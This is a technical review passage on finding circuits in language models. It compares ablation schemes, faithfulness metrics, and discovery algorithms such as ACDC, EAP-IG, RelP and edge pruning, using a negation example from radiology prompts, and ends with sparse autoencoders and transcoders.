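Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the pneumonia example, a circuit found with zero ablation would have to include whatever makes the model predict an adjective after "Pneumonia is". With counterfactual ablation, the circuit could leave this out, because the model predicts an adjective in both prompts. Counterfactual ablation therefore seems better for locating the components that respond to "no".

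### The faithfulness formula

Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

- $m$ is the score, here the logit difference averaged over prompts.
- $m(N)$ is the score of the full network, 4.0 in the example.
- $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. If every component and the token input take their counterfactual values, this is just the counterfactual run, which scores −3.0.
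- $m(C)$ is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated.

Suppose a circuit of a few heads and MLP blocks scores 3.3. Then

$$f = \frac{3.3 - (-3.0)}{4.0 - (-3.0)} = \frac{6.3}{7.0} = 0.9$$

The circuit recovers 90% of the full model's difference between the two prompts. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than ablating everything, and a negative score means it does worse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same scale for the opposite experiment, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. The ideal score in that experiment is 0.

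The baseline $m(\varnothing)$ affects faithfulness even if the circuit's own score stays the same. Under mean ablation the empty circuit might score 0.5 instead of −3.0, and a circuit scoring 3.3 would then have a faithfulness of 0.80. Wang and colleagues used no baseline and divided the circuit's score by the full model's, which here would give 0.83. Faithfulness figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

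A circuit scoring 4.7 would have a faithfulness of 1.1. A value above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, usually because it omits components that work against that answer, such as the negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small. As a description of the model, a circuit with a faithfulness of 1.1 is as inaccurate as one with a faithfulness of 0.9.

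Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, plot the results as a curve, and report two areas. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and the line at 1 is larger for circuits that depart further from the full model, in either direction. The second area is more useful for negation, because a circuit that leaves out the components behind the model's mistakes cannot explain them.

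### How much the score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues kept the published indirect-object circuit fixed and varied the test. The circuit had scored 87% on the original test, but its scores across the variations ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Replacing activations with counterfactual values gave lower scores than replacing them with means, and ablating at all token positions gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit specifies. Ablating individual edges gave much higher scores than ablating whole components, with a median well over 100% when the test took token positions into account.

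They also examined tiny transformers compiled from a known program, where the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. In one of them, a certain edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under counterfactual ablation, which leaves it intact. Three discovery algorithms had earlier appeared to fail on this model because researchers ran them with counterfactual ablation but defined the correct circuit with zero ablation. When researchers used counterfactual ablation both to run the algorithms and to define the correct circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

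In Seth and colleagues' results, changing the ablation reversed the ranking of two discovery methods. On the indirect-object task, EAP-GP, a gradient-based method, scored 1.00 with counterfactual values outside the circuit and 0.22 with zeros. CD-T, which tracks each component's contribution through the model without gradients, went from 0.89 to 1.00. These figures come from one model and one random seed. Seth and colleagues also cite Miller and colleagues for the claim that the choice of ablation can reverse such rankings, but Miller and colleagues do not put it that way, and they mainly measured how the scores of fixed circuits change.

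Another reversal appears in Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They tested four circuits in a small attention-only transformer that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. These are the faithfulness scores:

| Circuit | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| ACDC, 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
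| ACDC, 52 edges | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
| Gradient-based, 500 edges | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

The circuit found by hand scores highest under mean ablation and lowest under counterfactual ablation. The gradient-based circuit scores lowest under mean ablation but highest under optimal ablation.

Small circuits may be the most sensitive to the choice of ablation, which is a problem for a method that looks for the smallest one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, tested its circuits first with counterfactual ablation and then with mean ablation. After the switch, accuracy on the same documentation task fell to zero for a 64-edge circuit in Gemma 3 1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama 3.2 3B, but a 512-edge circuit in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. Among circuits found without this training, those that stayed accurate when the ablation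 changed generally contained most of the model's edges.

The ablation used in the search also affects the comparison. Mueller and colleagues ran one gradient-based search on GPT-2 small with different replacement values, then tested every circuit with counterfactual ablation. The circuits found with counterfactual values were on average 0.03 away from perfect faithfulness, compared with 0.29 for mean values and 0.30 for optimal values. They expected this because the search with counterfactual values most closely resembled the test.

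Some findings hold up when the ablation changes. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on six tasks and five models with means instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small by ablating them in combination to find backups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with zeros, means, resampled values and random noise. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored 0.60 to 0.75. To show that a result is stable, a researcher has to repeat the test with at least one other ablation.

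A circuit's score can also depend on the unit of ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the edges that ACDC had selected with keeping every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge. Keeping every outgoing edge raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A study that claims to have found particular edges should therefore keep only those edges when it tests the circuit.

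### What an average can hide

Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and the fully ablated model −3.0 on each of two negated prompts, while the circuit scores 8.6 on the first and −2.0 on the second. The circuit's average score is 3.3, so its faithfulness is 0.9, as before, but the individual faithfulness values are 1.66 and 0.14. On the second prompt, the circuit scores "present" above the correct answer, so its output includes a disease that the radiologist ruled out.

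Real circuits show this kind of spread. For the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can again occur when the divisor, here the full model's logit difference, is close to zero.

The outliers also make the score depend on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores 6.0 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit scores 5.0 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, while dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives 192%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the circuit's score was substantially higher.

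Zhang and colleagues tested for a more specific failure by measuring how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. With mean ablation, the 26-head indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong, where the circuit usually gave the correct name. Optimal ablation did not help. Faithfulness was 0.906, and agreement on the model's errors fell to 10.0%.

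Errors tend to occur where the model only slightly prefers one answer, so small disturbances can flip them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers where the model's preference was equally slight, and a gap in agreement remained in every indirect-object circuit they tested. They then searched for what the 26-head circuit was missing and added 63 combinations of head and token position. On 26,000 new sentences, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points.

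GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of these sentences wrong, so its errors hardly affect the average. But the open models that Zhou and colleagues tested preferred the wrong answer on roughly half of the negated prompts. A negation circuit that reproduced only the correct answers would leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained, so a study should report agreement separately for the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

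## Algorithms that search for the smallest subgraph

A faithfulness score applies to a circuit that a researcher already has. To find one, the researcher must choose among the model's many edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues counted 11,467 edges in the 160M-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models built for research, and 80,581 in the 410M version. The count depends on layers and heads rather than parameters, so the 1B version, which has fewer of both than the 410M version, has only 10,009 edges. The count also depends on how the researcher defines the graph. Pythia-160M has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small but about a third of the edges, because Bayat Makou and colleagues treated each head's query, key and value inputs as a single input.

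Nobody can test every subset of so many edges, so the algorithms below use shortcuts, and none is guaranteed to return the smallest circuit.

### Removing one edge at a time

ACDC needs pairs of clean and counterfactual prompts, a graph and a threshold $\tau$. It starts from the full model and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it does the following:

1. It replaces the value that the edge carries with the value from the counterfactual prompt. Edges that it has already removed keep their counterfactual values.
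2. It measures the KL divergence between the full model's next-token predictions and the predictions of what is left.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than $\tau$, it removes the edge for good. Otherwise it restores the edge.

In symbols, ACDC removes edge $e$ from the current circuit $C$ if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{C \setminus e}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_C) < \tau$$

where $P$ is the full model's distribution and $P_C$ is the circuit's. Bayat Makou and colleagues print this rule without the second term. But the circuits they used to choose thresholds had divergences of 0.24 to 0.50, while the thresholds were between 0.00025 and 0.0016, so the test must apply to the increase.

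On the pneumonia prompts, the search would usually keep an edge that carries information about "no", because replacing the edge's value moves the prediction towards "present". It would remove an edge that carries the same value on both prompts.

The threshold largely determines the size of the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried eleven values for each model, plotted circuit size against divergence, and picked one of the best trade-offs by hand. For Pythia-410M, three neighbouring thresholds gave circuits of 5,949, 3,444 and 2,073 edges.

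ACDC measures each edge's effect in the circuit left by all earlier removals, which is a strength, but it never revisits earlier decisions. Suppose two edges carry the same information about "no". ACDC can remove the first because the second still supplies that information, and must then keep the second. The finished circuit contains only one of them, and the order of testing determines which. ACDC can also miss components that push the model away from the right answer.

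ACDC is slow because it needs a separate forward pass (one run of the model) for every edge. The experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues took about 736 GPU-hours on models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, including 289 hours to choose the thresholds. But the resulting circuits can be very small. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, and these included all five types of component that researchers had found by hand.

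### Estimating all the edges at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces thousands of patching experiments with one calculation. It also needs paired prompts, and a score $m$ such as the logit difference. The researcher runs both prompts, saves the activations, and then makes one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how a small change anywhere in the model would affect the output. As Seth and colleagues write it, the score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

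$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and the derivative, or gradient, is the rate at which the score changes with the receiver's input. Multiplying the difference between the two outputs by the gradient estimates how far the logit difference would fall if the edge switched to its counterfactual value. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate this for every edge, however many the graph has.

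The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, which it often doesn't. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite an earlier test on Python documentation in which EAP's estimates accounted for only about 27% of the variation in the real patching effects. EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC, because a circuit depends more on the ranking of the edges than on their exact scores.

EAP's estimate can fail completely where the logit difference has levelled off. Suppose the logit difference rises by 1 as an edge's value goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the edge carries 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, actually patching it would lower the logit difference by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

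EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, reduces this problem by averaging the slope at several points between the two prompts:

$$s_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{Z} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{point } k}$$

With $Z = 5$, the points in the example are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so the average slope is 0.2 and the edge's score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Ten points would give 0.9, close to the true effect of 1.

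EAP-IG has two versions. EAP-IG-inputs blends the token vectors of the two prompts and runs the model on each blend, so the compute it needs grows with $Z$. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations inside the model one layer at a time, which multiplies the compute by the number of layers. A point halfway between "no" and "clear" doesn't correspond to any word, so part of the average comes from inputs the model never sees in practice.

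EAP and EAP-IG score each edge with the rest of the model intact. If two edges can each supply the answer alone, replacing either one changes little. Both may then rank too low to enter the circuit, whereas ACDC would keep one of them.

### Relevance patching

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses a different remedy for unreliable gradients, called relevance patching (RelP). RelP runs the model normally but simplifies the backward pass. It treats the attention weights, the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream, and part of each neuron's activation function as constants at the values they took on this prompt. Where the model multiplies two computed quantities together, RelP halves the gradient so that it does not count the effect twice. A component $v$ then scores

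$$\text{RelP}(v) = (v - v')\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{linear}}}{\partial v}$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are its clean and counterfactual values and $m_{\text{linear}}$ is the score of the simplified model. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP found better circuits than integrated gradients in almost every comparison, with one backward pass instead of ten.

RelP can also run without counterfactual prompts if the researcher sets $v'$ to zero. The score is then the component's value times its gradient. The logit difference still requires a right and a wrong answer.

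RelP treats attention weights as constants, so no gradient flows through them. It therefore assigns no attribution to a head's effect on where later heads attend. Some heads matter only through this effect, such as the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit. If "no" works by redirecting attention, RelP could miss the heads responsible.

### Learning which edges to keep

Edge pruning turns the search into a training problem. It gives every edge an adjustable weight $z$ between 0 and 1, called a mask, and each component receives a mixture of clean and counterfactual values:

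$$\text{input to } v = \sum_{u} \big[\, z_{uv}\, x_u + (1 - z_{uv})\, x'_u \,\big]$$

Training adjusts all the masks together, with the model's own weights fixed. One part of the objective keeps the predictions close to the full model's, and another pushes the masks towards zero. The masks have to end at 0 or 1, because an edge that is 40% in the circuit is hard to interpret. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, give the formula that encourages this:

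$$z = \min\!\Big(1, \max\!\big(0,\; 1.2\,\sigma\big(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{r}{1-r} + \log \alpha\big) - 0.1\big)\Big)$$

$\log\alpha$ is a learned parameter for each edge, $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ maps its input to the same range. The formula stretches the result to the range −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips it to between 0 and 1, which makes many masks exactly 0 or 1.

Because edge pruning trains its masks together, it can learn to keep only one of two duplicate edges, which methods that score edges separately cannot do. Citing earlier work, Bayat Makou and colleagues report that edge pruning found circuits in GPT-2 with fewer than half as many edges as ACDC's or EAP's at the same faithfulness, and that researchers had run it on a 13-billion-parameter model. However, edge pruning is difficult to tune. Mondorf and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps per task and used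 an automated search over ten settings, several of which ended up with different values for each model and task. A mask also has no sign, so it does not show whether an edge supports or opposes the right answer.

IBCircuit, from Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, learns masks without counterfactual prompts. It blends each component's output $h_i$ with random noise:

$$\hat h_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

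The noise has the same mean and variance as the component's outputs over the current batch of prompts. Training looks for weights $\lambda_i$ that let in as much noise as possible while keeping the predictions close to the full model's:

$$\mathcal L = D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_C) + \beta\, I$$

Here $I$ is an upper bound on how much information still gets through, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The method is named after this trade-off, which is called an "information bottleneck". The components with the highest $\lambda_i$ form the circuit, up to a size the researcher chooses. A second version puts a weight on every edge.

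IBCircuit doesn't need paired prompts, which is convenient but makes the search less specific. It looks for everything the model needs to make its prediction, so on the pneumonia prompts it should also keep the components that make the model predict an adjective. The noise varies around the batch average, so each batch should mix "no" and "clear" prompts, as with mean ablation.

### From scores to a circuit

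EAP, EAP-IG and RelP rank edges, and the researcher still has to select a circuit from the ranking. The simplest way is to take the top $k$ edges, but these may not connect. An edge into a head is useless if every edge out of that head falls outside the top $k$.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes three improvements by a team including Yaniv Nikankin. First, the team noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score could be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, so they recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. Second, they reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with the edges that had the largest absolute scores. Third, they replaced greedy selection with integer programming, which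 assigns each edge a 0 or a 1 and solves for the whole set at once.

All three use scores from an existing method, so they need counterfactual prompts whenever that method does. The bootstrap seems especially useful for negation, because an edge that helps with "no" may hurt with "denies". Unstable signs in pooled data could be an early indication that the model uses different mechanisms for different cues.

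### A benchmark for the algorithms

Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to test such methods on shared data. It has four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the easy and challenging parts of the ARC dataset. None of them tests negation. The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

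The benchmark's two measures are the areas on the plot of faithfulness against circuit size. Write $f(C_k)$ for the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

CPR is the integrated circuit performance ratio, where higher is better, and CMD is the integrated circuit–model distance, where 0 is best. These are some of the CMD scores from 2025, for circuits found and tested with counterfactual values:

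| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen | Colour questions, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | ARC easy, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
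| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| EAP-IG on whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The dashes mark combinations that took too much time or memory. Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs has the best average performance on both measures. Selecting whole components does badly, partly because each component counts as all of its outgoing edges, so the circuits cannot be as sparse.

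Surprisingly, patching every edge individually, which EAP only approximates, did far worse than EAP on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they used too few prompts, as the method is so slow. They also point out that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

They also trained a small model to contain a known indirect-object circuit and measured how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81, EAP 0.73 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.71, while patching every edge scored 0.28. The method that did best overall on CMD was therefore not the best at finding the true edges, at least in this one model.

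### What the two areas measure

CMD gives little weight to small circuits. The horizontal axis runs evenly from 0% to 100% of the edges, so circuits with more than half the edges account for half of the area, and those with fewer than 5% account for a twentieth. For example, random edges scored 0.75 on GPT-2, the same CMD that would result if faithfulness were zero up to half of the edges and then rose in a straight line to 1.

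A method whose circuits fail completely at every tested size up to 2% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 5% upwards would have a CMD of 0.034, about the same as EAP-IG-inputs scored on GPT-2. A low CMD is therefore good evidence that a method ranks edges sensibly, but it doesn't show that the method finds the smallest circuit. Judging that requires looking at the left end of the curve, where the circuits are smallest.

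CPR also needs care because a method's CPR and CMD can come from different circuits. Arad and colleagues report that EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 on indirect objects in Gemma 2 2B, so its circuits must leave out much of what works against the right answer. They report a CMD of 0.04 for the same method and task. One set of circuits cannot produce both numbers, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 means CMD is at least 2.20. Probably the circuits for CPR keep the edges with the highest positive scores, while those for CMD keep the edges with the largest scores of either sign.

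### The 2025 shared task and later results

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a competition on the benchmark. Only three teams entered the circuit track, with eight methods between them, and most did not attempt every task.

Mondorf and colleagues combined methods by starting edge pruning from EAP-IG scores, then averaging the result with the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Over three combinations of model and task, the average CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs. The average CMD was 0.03 for both, so the combined method found circuits that do the task better but do not match the model more closely. Arad and colleagues list slightly different EAP-IG baselines, which are the same as those Mondorf and colleagues report for the public test data, not the private data used for the ranking. The combined method has a higher CPR than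 either set of baselines, but the public baselines have an average CMD of 0.04, so against them it would also appear to match the model more closely.

Nikankin's team had CMD scores of 0.01 to 0.08 on eight of the nine combinations they entered. On the ninth, colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B, their method scored 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole routes from input to output instead of edges. Their CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen. Arad and colleagues found no clear overall winner. They also write that all the entries were better than the strongest baselines or comparable to them, but the scores of 0.45 and 0.57 contradict this.

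The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that RelP outperformed the other attribution methods on the benchmark.

### When EAP-IG fails and ACDC succeeds

A result from June 2026 appears to contradict the benchmark. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the model should supply the sixth. For each model, the team found a circuit with ACDC, ranked the edges with EAP-IG using ten steps, and kept the same number of top-ranked edges as ACDC had kept. The table gives accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right word ranks first in the whole vocabulary. The last column shows the smallest tested EAP-IG circuit that recovered at least half of the full model's accuracy.

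| Model | Edges kept by ACDC | ACDC | EAP-IG, same size | EAP-IG, larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.36 at 1.5 times the size |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.49 at 2 times |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.58 at 3 times |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.58 at 3 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.60 at 5 times |

In the four models from 160M upwards, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC.

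The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Mueller and colleagues ranked EAP-IG first without including ACDC among their baselines. CMD's weighting also hides failures in small circuits, and ACDC's circuits in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have fewer than 5% of the edges.

But the weighting cannot be the whole explanation. In Pythia-160M, EAP-IG had an accuracy of only 0.49 with about a quarter of the edges. If faithfulness in the benchmark had been that low with a quarter of the edges, CMD would have been well above the 0.01 to 0.04 that EAP-IG scored on indirect objects.

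Differences in scoring probably explain much of the rest. The benchmark compares the logits of two answers, while the copying task requires the right word to outscore about 50,000 other tokens. A circuit could therefore preserve the right word's lead over one wrong answer and still have an accuracy of zero. ACDC also has an advantage on the copying task because it selects edges by their effect on the whole output distribution.

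Bayat Makou and colleagues selected the top-ranked edges without checking that they were connected, and they warn that such a set may not form a working circuit. Duplicate edges would add to the problem, because EAP-IG can rank both copies low while ACDC keeps one.

Seth and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They ran six algorithms on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and required each to return the same number of whole components. They measured faithfulness using counterfactual values outside the circuit. The last column shows the share of 15 heads from the published circuit that appear among each algorithm's top 15 components.

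| Algorithm | Needs counterfactual prompts | Time, including testing | Faithfulness | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | yes | 66 s | 1.00 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | yes | 87 s | 1.00 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | yes | 140 s | 1.00 | 67% |
| ACDC | yes | 3,322 s | 0.21 | 13% |
| IBCircuit | no | 63 s | 0.49 | 33% |
| CD-T | no | 25 s | 0.89 | 0% |

ACDC took 55 minutes and came last on faithfulness. Seth and colleagues attribute the low faithfulness to the test rather than the search. ACDC determines how many edges to keep, and converting those edges into a fixed number of components discards most of what it found. Each method did badly when the researchers converted its output to the form that suited the other.

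A fair comparison would require running ACDC on the benchmark's tasks, giving EAP-IG a selection step that keeps the circuit connected, and reporting both accuracy and logit difference at each circuit size. Until then, it seems reasonable to trust EAP-IG for ranking edges quickly and to be sceptical of the very small circuits it produces.

### Larger models

Running one forward pass per edge is usually infeasible for a model with billions of parameters. EAP-IG and RelP scale much better because the number of passes does not depend on the number of edges. Mueller and colleagues found that learned masks reached memory limits before time limits.

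Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid interventions altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the activations of $N$ components while the model reads ordinary prompts, and then predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components:

$$\hat A = \arg\min_A \; \|X - A^\top X\|^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

$X$ holds the recorded activations, and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from component $i$ to component $j$. The researchers fix $A_{ij}$ at zero whenever $i$ does not come before $j$ in the model. The penalty $\lambda \|A\|_1$ sets most of the other links to zero, and the nonzero links form the circuit. The method needs one forward pass per prompt, with no backward passes or counterfactuals.

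Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 small models with known circuits and on the indirect-object task. Its circuits were about as accurate as those from EAP and EAP-IG, and it took much less time. They also applied it to models of up to 9 billion parameters. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of places in the model that the researcher records, so it may not always save time. Their analysis probably understates CircuitLasso's advantage over EAP-IG, because it counts only two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt for EAP-IG, which is what plain EAP needs.

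The links in $A$ are statistical, however. Two heads that both respond to "no" will have related activations even if neither affects the other. The regression is also linear, so it may miss a component that responds to "no" and "pneumonia" only when they occur together. Yin and colleagues describe their result as a map of dependencies rather than a measurement of each edge's causal effect. For negation, such a map could suggest where to patch, but patching would still be needed to measure causal effects.

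### What CircuitKIT automates

Seth and colleagues released the software library CircuitKIT in 2026. They have tested six of its thirteen algorithms, the ones in the timing table, on several model families. The other seven, including RelP, have been tested only on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. The library does not include edge pruning.

The CircuitKIT library automates much of the preparation. A researcher can supply a spreadsheet and a template such as "There is {cue} evidence of {disease}. {disease} is", and CircuitKIT fills in the prompts, checks their lengths and passes them to the chosen algorithm. Before the search, it can grade a dataset green, yellow or red on criteria that include whether the answers are single tokens, whether the model usually gets them right, and whether the logit difference gives a usable signal. If there are no counterfactual prompts, it offers IBCircuit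 or CD-T. After the search, it tests the circuit in several ways and compares it with random circuits of the same size.

CircuitKIT can also generate the counterfactual prompts, but its standard options swap a name or another content word. In the pneumonia prompt, that could change only the disease, which, as with the asthma prompt, would not isolate negation. CircuitKIT does have an option for negation, but researchers have to call it from their own code. Writing both prompts in the spreadsheet is simpler and safer.

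### Choosing a method for negation

The pneumonia prompts come in matched pairs of equal length, so a researcher can use any of these methods. EAP-IG-inputs is a sensible start, with five to ten steps, counterfactual values and the logit difference as the score. It takes minutes on a small model and is practical on one with several billion parameters. The researcher should rank edges by absolute score, since the edges that favour "present" may help explain the model's mistakes.

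The next step is to build circuits of many sizes and plot both accuracy on the negated prompts and logit difference against circuit size. If accuracy recovers only in much larger circuits, the small ones are missing something, regardless of their faithfulness scores.

On a small model, ACDC can then reduce the circuit further. To save time, the researcher can first discard the edges with EAP-IG scores near zero and run ACDC on the rest, after checking that they still reproduce the full model's answers. Discarding four-fifths of the edges in Pythia-1.4B would save about 64,000 forward passes. The check is essential because ACDC cannot restore an edge that EAP-IG wrongly discarded. Basing the threshold on the logit difference as well as KL divergence is also worthwhile, because KL divergence registers changes unrelated to negation.

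Edge pruning is a good alternative if the researcher suspects that several heads duplicate one another and has the time to tune it.

Real radiology reports rarely come in matched pairs. IBCircuit or the unpaired form of RelP can produce a list of candidate components from unpaired reports, but they cannot separate negation from everything else the model does with a report. The researcher would still need to write some paired prompts and patch the candidates on them.

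## Circuits built from neurons or learned features

Suppose a search on the pneumonia prompts returns eight attention heads and five MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. This circuit shows which components matter but not what they compute, because each MLP block contains 3,072 neurons and each head moves a vector of 64 numbers that nobody has described.

A component may also do several unrelated jobs. For example, a head that carries "no" to "pneumonia" might also match brackets in computer code. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives this as the reason for looking for smaller units. Individual neurons are the obvious alternative, but many of them also respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

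### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features. It takes a vector $h$ from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 10, and computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The function $f$ keeps these activations from going negative, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction in the model's activations. There are far more features than entries in $h$, often 32 times as many. Training usually minimises

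$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

over a large body of text. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero on any given token. Nothing in this objective asks for features that a person would recognise, though many turn out to be recognisable. Researchers work out a feature's meaning afterwards, from the passages that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. A feature that is active on "pneumonia" after "no" but not after "clear" would be a candidate for "negated finding".

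The reconstruction always leaves an error, $e = h - \hat h$. It contains whatever the features missed, which may include part of the negation signal, and it comes with no labels. A researcher who edits a feature and then feeds the reconstruction back into the model has also deleted the error, so the measured effect mixes the two changes. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that keeps the error in place:

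$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

If the "negated finding" feature has an activation of 5, setting it to 0 subtracts five times the feature's direction and changes nothing else.

Several learned features may each cover part of one concept. For example, one might respond to "no" before a disease and another to "no" before an ordinary noun. A specialised feature can also absorb a general one, so a feature for "denies" might be active while the general negation feature stays at zero, even though the sentence is negated. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

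An SAE describes what a vector contains, but not how an MLP block turns the features in its input into those in its output. A transcoder learns to predict the block's output from its input through a layer of sparse features, so it can stand in for the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer contributes to the predicted output of the MLP block there and of every later one:

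$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, and $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted output of the block in layer $\ell$.

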